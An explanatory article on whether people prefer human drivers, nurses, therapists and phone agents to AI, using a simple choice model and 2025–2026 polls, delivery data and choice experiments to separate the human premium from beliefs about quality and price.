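# Do people prefer human drivers, nurses, therapists and phone agents to AI, and does better quality change their choice?

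## What a preference for a human provider is and how it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of the work of taxi drivers, nurses, psychotherapists and telephone agents. Economists, psychologists and marketing researchers study whether customers want it to, and their evidence seems to conflict. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports that 71% of the 5,119 US adults whom the Pew Research Center polled in February 2026 would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Yet that winter, people paid more to ride in Waymo's robotaxis (taxis with no human driver) than its rivals with drivers charged. According to Obi, an app that compares fares, the median Waymo ride cost $17.25 and the median Uber $14.94.

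These two facts are compatible. Only 5% of the adults in the poll had ever ridden in a driverless car, so Waymo could be filling its cars with the minority who like the idea. Or people who dislike the idea may ride anyway because the service is good enough to outweigh their dislike. Or people's answers to pollsters may be a poor guide to what they do. We need a few definitions and one line of algebra to tell these explanations apart.

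### Stated and revealed preference

A stated preference is what people say they want or would choose, with nothing at stake. A revealed preference is one inferred from choices people make with their own money, time or health. The Pew figure measures stated preference, while Waymo's paid rides are evidence of revealed preference.

Economists put the preference for a human and the preference for better quality on one scale with willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up for an option or a feature. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people directly. In a discrete choice experiment, people instead choose repeatedly between described options that differ in price and other features, and the researcher infers from their choices how much each feature is worth to them. Respondents spend no money of their own in either method, but they can in the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism.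 A participant names a maximum price, and a random draw then sets the actual price. If the actual price is below the maximum, the participant buys at that price, and otherwise keeps the money. Participants gain nothing by understating their maximum, because it doesn't affect the price they pay.

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay or choose and what they do when the choice is real. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 77 studies that measured both hypothetical and real willingness to pay for the same product or service. The hypothetical amounts were 21% higher on average. Indirect methods overstated willingness to pay more than direct questions did, contrary to the usual view in marketing. In their model, direct questions overstate it by 9% for an everyday product and indirect methods by 19%. For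 specialty goods, which buyers make some effort to find, the figures are 28% and 40%. The raw average overstatement was smaller for services than for products (about 7% against 28%), but the difference was not significant once the model accounted for other features of the studies. Some estimates are much larger, such as the factor of two in *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which draws on 87 valuation studies.

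If people overstate what they would pay for a human therapist and for an equally good AI one by the same 21%, the stated difference between the two is also 21% too large. This bias exaggerates how much people prefer human providers, but it doesn't change which provider they appear to prefer.

*Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies that tested how well people's hypothetical choices predicted their later yes-or-no decisions. The experiments correctly predicted 89% of the people who took up a vaccine, screening test or treatment, but only 52% of those who declined, so they predicted too much uptake. A survey would therefore be expected to exaggerate demand for a new AI service, but the robotaxi puzzle suggests the opposite. Perhaps this is because people feel social pressure to say yes to vaccination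 but not to a driverless car.

### The choice rule

Take a customer who can have the same job done by a human or by an AI. Let *b* be the money value, to this customer, of the AI's quality advantage. Let *s* be the price saving from choosing the AI. Let *h* be the human premium, the extra value the customer puts on a provider being human when quality and price are equal. Choosing the AI gains *b* + *s* and gives up *h*, so the customer chooses the AI when

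*b* + *s* > *h*, or equivalently *b* > *h* − *s*.

The quality threshold, *h* − *s*, is how much better the AI must be, at given prices, before this customer picks it. Any of the terms can be negative. For example, *s* is negative when the AI costs more than the human, and *b* is negative when the AI is worse. The rule depends on what the customer believes, so an excellent safety record adds nothing to *b* if the rider has never heard of it.

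Suppose a rider has a positive, finite premium for a human driver and would pay $4 extra to have one in an otherwise identical taxi. If the robotaxi is $1 cheaper, the threshold is $3, meaning the rider will choose it only if its better quality is worth more than $3 to them. A shorter wait worth $2 is not enough, but a shorter wait and a smoother ride together worth $5 are. If the robotaxi instead costs $2 more than the taxi, the threshold rises to $6 and the same $5 of quality is no longer enough. An extra dollar's worth of quality affects the choice as much as a dollar off the robotaxi's fare.

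Small price changes can shift many customers between human couriers and delivery robots. *Human or Robot?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed 241,517 paid deliveries from parcel stations at 32 Chinese universities, where customers could book either. When one station cut the human courier's fee from 2 yuan to 1, the share choosing the robot fell by 27 percentage points relative to stations that kept their fees the same. Price changes of 0.6 to 1 yuan at three other stations moved the share by between 1 and 20 points. The large shift at the first station suggests that many customers there had no strong attachment to either kind of courier. Customers who paid for delivery were unusual, though, since people collected about 97% of all packages themselves.

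Some customers would pay to avoid a human, which makes their premium *h* negative. For example, a student who has ordered condoms might give up 3 yuan not to meet a courier, so *h* = −3. If the robot costs 1 yuan more and arrives later, and the student would pay 1 yuan to avoid the delay, then *b* + *s* = −2. This is greater than −3, so the student chooses the robot even though it is slower and more expensive. Li and colleagues found that customers were 11 percentage points more likely to choose the robot when the package held sex products, contraceptives or lingerie. This is good evidence that embarrassment lowers *h*, but it is less certain that it pushes *h* below zero, because the data don't show how much customers valued the difference in quality.

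Fear of judgement matters in conversation too. In three studies, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants whether they would rather talk about a recent emotional experience with a chatbot or with another participant, who was a stranger. Between 63% and 76% picked the chatbot, and they expected the human to be far more judgemental. In a further study, where the question did not specify a stranger, more people preferred a human for personal matters. A person's *h* can evidently be different for a friend or a trained therapist than for somebody met online.

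In a **categorical refusal**, the customer rejects an AI provider however good or cheap it is, so no quality threshold exists and *h* is infinite. For example, a patient who pays $150 a session for therapy is offered a free AI therapist, so *s* = 150. The patient accepts that the AI would bring a faster recovery, and would pay $5,000 for that recovery from a human. The patient still refuses the AI, although its combined advantage is worth $5,150, and would refuse it even if that advantage were ten times as large.

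Some people say they would oppose AI in certain jobs even if it performed better. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 US adults to rate occupations twice, first assuming current AI and then assuming an AI that outperformed people at lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30% to 58% of occupations, so much of the resistance was about quality and price. Resistance persisted for therapists, clergy and childcare workers. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* similarly found that most opponents of AI would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial.

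Such answers should be read cautiously for two reasons. First, Friis and Riley's respondents were judging what should happen to an occupation, and someone who objects to AI therapists in general might still use one at a bad moment. Second, it is easy to say you would refuse at any price when no one is offering you money. If a questionnaire offers at most $100, a person with a human premium of $500 will give the same answers as a person who would refuse any amount.

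To measure *h* directly, a researcher has to hold quality fixed and vary only what the customer knows about the provider. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did this with computer games, which participants bought with real money under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. An AI had designed some of the games alone, and people working with an AI coding agent had designed the others. Buyers who did not know which was which would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games (*b*), and buyers who did know would pay 6.0 cents more (*b* − *h*). The difference of 0.8 cents is the human premium, *h*, and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Buyers never meet a game's designer, so the result is weak evidence about nurses, but this is the cleanest method available. It also works for text chat and, if the AI's voice is good enough, for phone calls, but not for taxis, because passengers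 can see whether there is a driver.

### What counts as comparable quality

*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) defines the premium as what buyers pay for verified human labour beyond the price of "otherwise comparable synthetic output". Under this definition, someone who avoids robotaxis because they believe the cars crash more often may have a negative *b* but no human premium. A survey question that mentions "AI" without specifying its quality mixes the premium with *b*, since respondents make different assumptions about quality.

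In a car, quality is mainly safety, waiting time and comfort. Passengers can judge the wait and the ride, but they can hardly judge safety, because serious crashes are so rare that one person learns almost nothing about the risk from a lifetime of trips. They have to rely on statistics gathered over millions of miles, and to trust them. Comfort has to be split, with a quiet ride counted in *b*, since a human driver could keep quiet, and having nobody else in the car counted in *h*, since no human driver could provide that.

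The quality of therapy can be measured in at least two ways, and the results can differ. Clinicians track the change in symptoms, usually with a scored questionnaire before and after treatment. Clients also care whether they felt understood. Shi and colleagues measured something close to this by randomly assigning participants to a five-minute text conversation with an AI or a human, regardless of which they had asked for. Participants then rated the conversation's empathy, their enjoyment and satisfaction, and their wish to continue. The AI scored higher than the human on empathy, enjoyment and the wish to continue only among participants who had wanted the AI. However, a language model that scored the AI's replies rated them equally empathic whether participants had wanted an AI or a human. The choice rule treats *b* and *h* as separate amounts, but in therapy they overlap, because part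 of the quality a client experiences comes from having the kind of listener the client wanted.

Nursing combines several jobs. One is clinical accuracy, such as spotting a deteriorating patient or catching a wrong dose, and software can compete with nurses on some of it. Another is physical care, such as washing and lifting patients and dressing wounds, which takes hands. A third is presence, which means being in the room with a frightened patient. It is debatable whether a machine could provide presence at all, or whether presence is just another name for *h*. An "AI nurse" that matches human nurses at advice over the phone is therefore comparable to them only on that task, and a patient who refuses one may be thinking of other tasks, such as washing.

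A phone agent's quality depends on whether the agent solves the caller's problem and how long that takes, including time on hold. These measures are easy to misread separately, because a short call may mean that the agent solved the problem quickly or that the caller gave up. If an agent answers immediately but doesn't solve the problem, the caller has to call again.

### Why a real choice can mislead

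Revealed preference is free of hypothetical bias, but it only shows a preference among the options a person actually had. Somebody who types to a chatbot at three in the morning may have nobody else to talk to. In that case, the choice shows that they prefer the chatbot to nothing, but gives no information about *h*. It is therefore important to distinguish substitution, the use of an AI service in place of a human one, from use by people who would otherwise have had no service. Shi and colleagues note that people who turn to AI for emotional support often lack access to human support, so a large number of users does not by itself show that many people have turned down a human. Likewise, not using an AI service does not necessarily show a preference for a human, since robotaxis run in only a handful of cities and most Americans who have never taken one have never been able to.

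Price also hides a preference. When someone leaves a $150 therapist for a free chatbot, their choice shows only that *h* is less than *b* + 150. They might think the chatbot is worse by $40 and value a human at $100 for being human, and they would still choose the chatbot, because the $150 saving minus $40 is $110, which is more than $100. If they can't afford the therapist, their use of the chatbot doesn't show even that, because they never had a choice between the two.

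Customers often do not choose whether a human or an AI serves them. A hospital decides what monitors its wards, and a bank decides what answers its phones. A caller who talks to the bank's AI agent therefore shows at most a willingness to tolerate it. Asking for a human, hanging up or changing banks is stronger evidence of a preference, although each also depends on how hard the company makes it.

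People who try a service first usually differ from those who try it later. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026. Of those with a graduate degree, 18.1% had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 3.1% of those with some college or an associate degree. The share was 12.8% among people aged 25 to 44 and 1.1% among those 65 and over, and men were more than twice as likely as women to have had a ride. Among past riders, 72% would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. A ride may make people more comfortable, but people who were already comfortable are also the most likely to have taken one, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two effects. In EVMagz, Ashwini Anburajan of Obi attributed riders' willingness to pay extra for a Waymo partly to excitement about something new,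 and that part of *b* should shrink as the cars become ordinary.

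## Opinion surveys on AI drivers, nurses, therapists and phone agents

Much of the evidence on stated preferences comes from opinion polls. They show how people feel about a service today, but pollsters rarely tell respondents how good the AI is. People who say they would rather have a human driver may therefore say so only because they think the computer drives worse.

### Drivers

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club, interviewed more than 1,000 US drivers in January 2025. FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports that 61% feared riding in a self-driving car, down from 66% a year earlier. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that the share who would trust one rose from 9% to 13%.

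Over a longer period the trend goes the other way. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on a yearly survey of licensed drivers who know at least something about vehicle automation. Their comfort with fully automated robotaxis and private cars fell over those six years, while their comfort with fully automated subways and trains rose. This is evidence against a general dislike of automated vehicles. The difference may reflect beliefs about safety, since a train on its own track encounters fewer unexpected hazards than a car in traffic.

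The survey question closest to a real purchase comes from YouGov. In August 2025, it asked 1,002 US adults which taxi they would choose if the price and convenience were the same, and 78% picked the one with a human driver, while 9% picked the driverless one. When YouGov asked 1,000 British adults the same question, 85% picked the human driver. Britons were also the most wary in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

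In the choice rule, equal prices set *s* to zero and equal convenience removes waiting time from *b*, but *b* still includes safety. Most people think human drivers are safer. In May 2026, YouGov asked 1,112 US citizens which is currently safer to ride in, a car driven by an average person or a driverless car (*Driverless Cars*, 2026). 65% chose the human-driven car and 7% the driverless car, while 12% saw no difference and 15% were unsure.

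A belief like this can hide even a negative human premium. Suppose a rider finds drivers tiresome and would pay $2 to be alone, so *h* = −2. The rider also believes the robotaxi is more likely to crash, which makes the trip worth $3 less to them, so *b* = −3. At equal fares *b* + *s* is −3, which is below −2, so the rider chooses the human driver and is counted in the 78%.

However, beliefs about crashes can't explain all of the 78%. If the two American polls describe the same population, at least 13% of adults (78 minus 65) would choose a human driver without believing that an average driver is safer. Some of them may be unsure about safety or have another kind of quality in mind. For example, 49% of YouGov's respondents listed the lack of human assistance as a disadvantage of driverless taxis. The share of adults with a positive human premium could therefore be below 13%, but it could also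 be higher, because some people who think humans drive more safely may also like having a driver.

People disagree about whether they want to interact with a driver. In the same survey, 34% counted "no social interaction" as an advantage of a driverless taxi and 27% counted it as a disadvantage. The most commonly chosen advantage was not having to tip, at 45%. Harris Poll UK's *UK consumers don't fully trust driverless taxis but would still use them* reported that 37% of British respondents liked the idea of fewer awkward or unwanted exchanges with drivers.

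When people say whether a taxi is "safe", they may be thinking of crime or of crashes. The University of Southern California (USC) surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, between February and May 2026. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that 23% rated driverless taxis safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for an Uber or Lyft with a driver (21% and 13% among women). But only 9% thought driverless taxis safe from crashes, the lowest rating of any form of transport in the survey. A woman who fears both her driver and the software has to weigh the two risks, and a question about safety in general would not show which she had in mind.

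Bishop reports that 40% of people who have ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of people who have not. Some of this gap, like the similar one that Batur and Pendyala found, arises because people who are already comfortable are more likely to try one. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four Americans wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and people who had ridden in a driverless car were just as likely to want this as people who had not. Robotaxi passengers normally have no such control, so many of them evidently ride without it even though they want it.

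YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026, even as their willingness to consider using it rose.

### Nurses and other medical staff

Pew's latest poll on AI in medicine surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026. In *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) report that 60% would be uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% would be comfortable. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that Pew asked how people would feel if their provider "relied on" AI. This wording does not specify how much the provider would still do.

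Pew also asked about eight separate tasks, and respondents could choose AI alone, AI with a final human review, or no AI. For translating for a patient, 26% would accept AI alone, another 52% would accept AI with human review, and 12% wanted no AI. For decisions on insurance claims, 5% would accept AI alone and 46% wanted no AI. About half or more would let AI analyse or explain scans and laboratory tests if a human reviewed the result.

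These are mostly tasks for doctors and office staff, and Pew did not ask about nurses by name. Nurses do explain test results, so the poll gives some support to the idea that patients would accept supervised AI for the informational part of nursing. It does not show whether they would let a machine wash them or sit with them after an operation.

Older people are less enthusiastic than younger people about driverless cars but more hopeful about medical AI. In YouGov's survey, 55% of people aged 65 and over were not at all enthusiastic about driverless cars, compared with 22% of those under 30. Yam and colleagues found that in the oldest group, 42% expected medical AI to improve patients' health and 26% expected it to make their health worse. Among adults under 30, 31% expected an improvement and 45% expected worse health, up from 29% in 2022. A general liking for AI would not explain this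 pattern. Older people need more medical care, and may see more to gain from AI in medicine.

Views also differed by income, with 55% of upper-income adults and a quarter of lower-income adults thinking AI would lead to better health outcomes. Upper-income adults were more willing to have AI handle prescription refills (86% against 59%). Lower-income adults, who have less access to human care and might gain most from a cheap alternative, were thus more doubtful about AI.

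Another Pew analysis, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026), found that 72% of adults think it extremely or very important that a provider tells them about any use of AI in their care. This does not prove that they would refuse it, because a patient might want to know in order to ask for a second opinion.

### Therapists

People are less willing to hand over mental health support to AI than help with travel, money or even physical health. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026 about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area. The survey asked them to suppose that an AI could do the task completely, then asked "how much of the task would you want it to do?" Answers ranged from none (0) to the entire amount (4).

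| Area | Average share of the task wanted from AI (0–4) | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 | not reported | 10.4% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

The travel tasks were things like booking a trip, so the first row does not measure trust in robotaxis. The mental health tasks included supporting someone in emotional distress and helping with coping strategies. People often handle these alone or with friends, so those who wanted no AI did not necessarily want a therapist. About two-thirds wanted AI to do at least a little.

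Part of the resistance seems to be doubt about quality. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents' trust in an AI agent averaged 2.49 for mental health, the lowest of the nine areas, and 3.02 across all of them. They trusted human workers more, at 3.41 on average, and teams of a human and an AI about as much as humans alone, at 3.43. In a statistical model that held their other answers constant, each extra point of trust in the AI was associated with about 0.47 points more desired automation, while concern about privacy made no measurable difference. The survey did not vary quality, so it can't show whether more people would accept a better AI therapist. People who dislike the idea of an AI therapist may also report low trust because they dislike it.

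Some evidence suggests that quality is not the only obstacle to accepting AI therapists. When Friis and Riley asked people to assume an AI that was better and cheaper than a human, they still found resistance to AI therapists. Written answers collected by Wheeler and colleagues suggest that people do accept a more limited role. Of those who wanted some AI help with emotional distress and described that help, 92% asked for assistance or collaboration, and one respondent wanted "a sounding board".

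The survey also asked what people would pay for an automated version of each task. The median was $10 for a one-time service and $5 for a monthly subscription. For mental health, the medians were $5 and $2, and 44% would pay nothing for the one-time service, compared with 29% across all areas. These amounts are not a good measure of how much people dislike AI, because travel, the area where people most wanted automation, had the same $5 median for a one-time service as mental health. People who expected the AI to save them money offered more, and many may have thought a free chatbot could do the job.

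The amounts also don't measure the human premium, because Wheeler and colleagues did not ask what the same people would pay a human. Someone who offers $5 for an AI's coping plan might offer $5 or $50 for an equally good one from a therapist, which would make the premium zero or $45.

This sample probably understates resistance to AI, because all 289 people had used it, 58% were men, and 62% had a positive attitude to it. Even so, almost a third of their answers on mental health were "none".

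### Phone agents

In a Johns Hopkins University survey reported in June 2026, more than 70% of Americans wanted a legal right to deal with a real person. Support was consistent across political parties and among people who view AI favourably. Respondents also wanted legal limits on AI in several fields, including mental health care. WDBO's *Hate AI support?* (2026) presents the demand for a real person as a finding about customer support, but the settings it lists are medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices. People who want a human in those settings may not mind using AI for customer support.

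People can support a right to reach a human without preferring a human for most calls. A caller may be content for an AI to handle nine calls out of ten and still value the right to reach a person on the tenth, when the AI has misunderstood the problem. This caller would support a law guaranteeing that right and then mostly use the AI. Poll respondents also don't have to pay for the right. If the company charged $2 for each call to a human, some supporters would pay and others would stay with the AI, and only then would we learn anything about how much extra they would pay for a human.

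Whom the AI works for also matters. Among Wheeler and colleagues' respondents who described how an AI should schedule their appointments, 77% wanted it to do the task itself, although one insisted on approving any appointment before the AI confirmed it. That AI would work for the customer, whereas callers may suspect that a company's AI phone agent is there to save money or prevent a refund. A human agent has the same employer, but callers may hope for more sympathy or discretion from a person.

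### How wording changes the answer

YouGov's May 2026 survey put several differently worded questions about driverless cars to the same people.

| Question | Favourable to driverless cars | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Which is currently safer to ride in? | 7% | 65% |
| How safe would you feel as a passenger? | 29% | 61% |
| Would you allow driverless taxis in your city or town? | 31% | 51% |
| Would you personally want to ride in one? | 36% | 55% |
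| Would widespread use reduce or increase deaths and injuries? | 21% | 34% |
| Which will be safer to ride in 50 years from now? | 30% | 34% |

The 36% includes the 4% who had already ridden in one. It is four times the 9% who chose a driverless taxi over a human-driven one at the same price and convenience. The polls were nine months apart, and their questions also differed in substance. Someone may want to try a driverless car once out of curiosity and still prefer a human driver for their daily commute.

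Refusal is equally sensitive to wording. In August 2025, 53% of Americans surveyed by YouGov said they would not be comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances. The other options were about the weather and did not include a proven safety record or a free ride, so the result does not show that half the population would refuse whatever the terms. When YouGov asked in May 2026 whether people would want to ride, only 33% chose the firmest answer, "definitely would not".

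The last row of the table is the closest this survey comes to varying quality. When people looked 50 years ahead, the 58-point gap in favour of human drivers shrank to 4 points. Similarly, YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners feel uncomfortable with the cars but tend to believe they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. If people are uncomfortable because of the cars' current safety, their discomfort should fade as they come to see the cars as safe, whereas discomfort that comes from wanting a person at the wheel should remain. To separate the two, a pollster would have to ask whether people would ride in a self-driving car that they already accepted was safer than a human-driven one.

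In medical polls, comfort with AI rises most when the question keeps a human in charge. Besides Pew's 30%, Handler, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Your doctor may already be using AI*, found that only one in four Americans were comfortable with their doctor using AI. Yet Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports a November 2026 Gallup poll in which a majority were comfortable with AI's involvement in their care, provided that human oversight remained. According to Yesil (2026), in *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*, 36% of primary care clinicians thought that their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions. That was 20 points below the patients' own figure, which implies that about 56% of patients were comfortable. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider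 oversight*, also reports that oversight is what makes patients comfortable.

The polls also differ in other ways, so wording doesn't explain the whole gap between 30% and 56%. But the direction of the gap fits earlier research. Wheeler and colleagues cite healthcare surveys in which people accepted AI more readily when researchers described it as assisting professionals rather than replacing them. Patients may expect a human reviewer to catch the AI's mistakes, or they may value having a responsible person involved even if that person never changes anything. A hospital that proved its AI made fewer errors without a reviewer would satisfy patients who want a reviewer only to catch mistakes, but not those who want a responsible person involved.

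People can also answer differently when asked about themselves and about society. The difference is small for driverless taxis, as the rows on riding in one and allowing them show, but large in medicine. Yam and colleagues found that Americans were evenly split on whether AI would improve patients' health (37%) or worsen it (36%), but 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own care, twice as many as were comfortable. So at least 24% of adults (60 minus 36) were uncomfortable with it but didn't expect it to worsen patients' health.

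This group is better evidence of a human premium than anything in the driving polls, but it isn't proof, because a patient may think that AI helps the average person but will miss what is unusual about their own case. According to Pasquini's summary of the poll, 47% also expected AI to make patients' relationships with their doctors worse, while 10% expected it to make them better. Like a nurse's presence, that relationship could count as quality or as part of the human premium.

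Some respondents are concerned about other people. In YouGov's survey, 59% named job losses among drivers as a disadvantage of riding in a driverless taxi, the same share that named technical malfunctions. A passenger who objects to the job losses may pay more for a human driver, as some shoppers do for fair-trade coffee, or may vote to limit robotaxis but still ride in them.

### Sponsors and samples

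Several of these pollsters sell related products or services. None has a robotaxi company's stake in a particular answer, but all of them benefit from a striking headline. Huseyin (2025), in *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows*, reports that 54% of more than 1,000 UK drivers would not use a fully self-driving car. Consumer Intelligence, which sells data to insurers and banks, ran that survey. Harris Poll UK used its poll to promote its own measure, the "Autonomous Acceptance Gap", which compares how likely people are to use a driverless taxi with how comfortable they feel about it. YouGov ran its August 2025 poll on a survey tool that it sells to businesses, and AAA sells car insurance and roadside assistance.

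However, the commercial polls had similar results to the rest. Pew, a non-profit, found that 23% of Americans would be at least somewhat comfortable riding in a driverless car. Batur and Pendyala, who are university researchers, found that 25% would be comfortable riding alone, and 29% of YouGov's opt-in panel would feel safe as a passenger. Because these results are so close, sponsorship or sampling is unlikely to explain the public's wariness. But none of the questions told people how often the cars crash, which could be a limitation of all three polls.

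## Hypothetical choices that vary quality and price

A researcher looking for a quality threshold has to tell people how good the AI is, and ideally what it costs, and see whether their answers change. Some surveys and experiments do this. They still measure stated preferences, but they come closer to measuring a threshold than a question about "AI" in general does.

### Jobs that people would keep human

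In their October 2025 survey, Friis and Riley asked about today's AI and then about a better and cheaper one. The survey covers the widest range of work. According to *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), each participant rated ten occupations, drawn at random from 940, after reading the job descriptions in a US government database. For each occupation, participants said whether AI should assist workers with the core tasks and, separately, whether it should fully automate those tasks.

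The rise from 30% to 58% is in the share of occupations that a majority would automate, and that share can jump even if few people change their minds. For example, a job is newly counted if support for automating it rises from 48% to 52%. Each occupation also had only about 25 raters, so support for any single job is uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points either way. The overall rise is far too large to be due to chance, but the survey does not reliably show how much support a particular job would gain.

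People were much more accepting of AI that assists workers. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) reports that 94% favoured this with today's AI and nearly 96% with the advanced version.

Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in a job is wrong however well it performs. Participants rated seven statements from 1 to 7, including one that the job "should remain off-limits to machines", and the researchers averaged the ratings. They classed an occupation as repugnant to automate if the 95% confidence interval around its average lay entirely above the midpoint of 4, and as permissible if the interval lay entirely below it. About 12% of occupations were classed as repugnant. Even these may have a sizeable minority of willing customers, because an average above 4 does not mean that everyone objected.

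*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists scores from both ends of the scale. Clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, and marriage and family therapists 5.64, while switchboard operators, including those at answering services, scored 2.52 and file clerks 2.17. Switchboard operators mostly connect calls and take messages, so their score may not apply to an agent who handles complaints. Those listed scores do not include nurses, taxi drivers or customer service representatives. Friis and Riley name caregiving as one of the protected fields, which could cover part of a nurse's work.

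A score for a whole occupation can also hide differences between its tasks. When Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals how they used AI, many accepted it for some parts of their jobs but not others. One academic would let AI pick out the key points for a lecture but not write the lecture. Patients may similarly distinguish between the informational and physical parts of nursing.

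About 42% of occupations lacked majority support for automation even when the AI was better and cheaper. Occupations that people found repugnant to automate can account for at most 12 of those 42 percentage points, so at least 30% of occupations lacked majority support even though people didn't see automating them as wrong. The SUFE article lists nuclear reactor operators and bakers among the jobs for which technical progress alone would not win support for automation. Some people may not have believed that an AI could outperform a reactor operator, even though the question told them to imagine it.

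People who approve of automating a service may also still not buy it. A shopper may think that supermarkets should be free to replace cashiers but still queue for a human one. The Harvard Business School AI Institute puts cashiers in a "latent" zone, where public acceptance is ahead of what AI can do, but this describes what people would permit, not which till they would use. Friis and Riley's scenario also raised quality and cut cost together, so it cannot show which of the two changed people's minds. They didn't specify whether customers would get any of the saving, either. Riley warns that "maybe people won't be as comfortable when it actually starts happening".

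Moral objections seem to affect behaviour. According to *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, people who scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition to AI later used it 42% less, in some cases more than a year after stating their view. But using AI 42% less is far from refusing it, and the figure is for AI in general rather than for these jobs.

People also weigh moral concerns against benefits when they judge how acceptable an AI is. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, surveyed 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability) each contributed to predicting how acceptable the uses were, and together they predicted 91.4% of the variation. This suggests that seeming unnatural makes a use less acceptable, but that a large enough benefit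 could often make up for it.

### How a discrete choice experiment yields a threshold

A discrete choice experiment is closer to a purchase than a rating is, because respondents have to give up one thing to get another. For example, a patient might choose between a 95% accurate AI consultation for $40 and a 90% accurate human one for $80.

From many such choices, the researcher estimates how much each feature adds to an option's appeal, *V*. A simple model is

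*V* = *a* × accuracy − *m* × price − *r* (if the provider is an AI),

where *a* is the value of one percentage point of accuracy, *m* is the weight of one dollar, and *r* is the dislike of AI. The probability of choosing option 1 over option 2 is then 1/(1 + *e*^−(*V*₁ − *V*₂)), so two equally appealing options each have a 50% chance. The researcher finds the values of *a*, *m* and *r* that best fit the choices people made.

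At equal prices, the AI and the human are equally appealing when the AI is *r*/*a* percentage points more accurate, because the extra accuracy then offsets *r*. This is the quality threshold. The human premium in dollars is *r*/*m*. If the AI is also *x* dollars cheaper, the threshold falls to (*r* − *mx*)/*a* points.

*Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Consultations*, a study by Yim, Chung and colleagues for a health economics conference in November 2026, reports an experiment of this kind with 713 adults in Hong Kong. The consultations varied in provider (an AI, a human clinician, or both), accuracy, cost, waiting time, length and follow-up. The dislike of AI-only care, *r*, ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 across medical specialties and was larger where the risk was higher. By the formula above, a typical respondent choosing between an AI and an otherwise identical human would pick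 the AI between 31% and 36% of the time. Some of those picks may be careless answers, which push any such figure towards 50%.

Respondents valued AI-only care at $67 to $158 less than care from a human clinician, depending on the specialty. The largest premium is 2.4 times the smallest, but the largest *r* is only 1.5 times the smallest, so *m* must also have varied. People worried less about price in some specialties than in others, which partly explains the $158 premium.

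Accuracy influenced choices more than any other feature. The conference abstract does not report how much patients would pay for each extra point of accuracy, so the $10 used here is an assumption. At that value and at equal prices, the AI would have to be about 7 points more accurate to offset a $67 premium and 16 points to offset a $158 premium. If human clinicians are already right 90% of the time, an AI can be at most 10 points more accurate, so even a perfect one would have to be at least $58 cheaper for a patient with the $158 premium to choose it. When quality has little room to rise and the price stays the same, a finite premium can therefore keep people from choosing an AI as firmly as a categorical refusal would.

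These amounts are also hypothetical. If they were 40% too high, the largest overstatement that Schmidt and Bijmolt's model gives for indirect methods, the real premium would be between $48 and $113. That would still be a lot to pay for a consultation that is no more accurate.

Yim and colleagues found three groups of respondents, which they called pragmatic, performance-oriented and AI-averse. The AI-averse group knew the most about AI, so teaching people about it may not reduce their resistance. Respondents preferred a clinician alone to a clinician with an AI, and preferred both to AI alone. The first preference is a little surprising, because both options include a clinician. Perhaps people expect a clinician who works with an AI to give them less attention.

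In other experiments, people also cared a great deal about how well medical AI works. In *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues reviewed 28 discrete choice experiments covering 30 medical uses of AI. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 uses.

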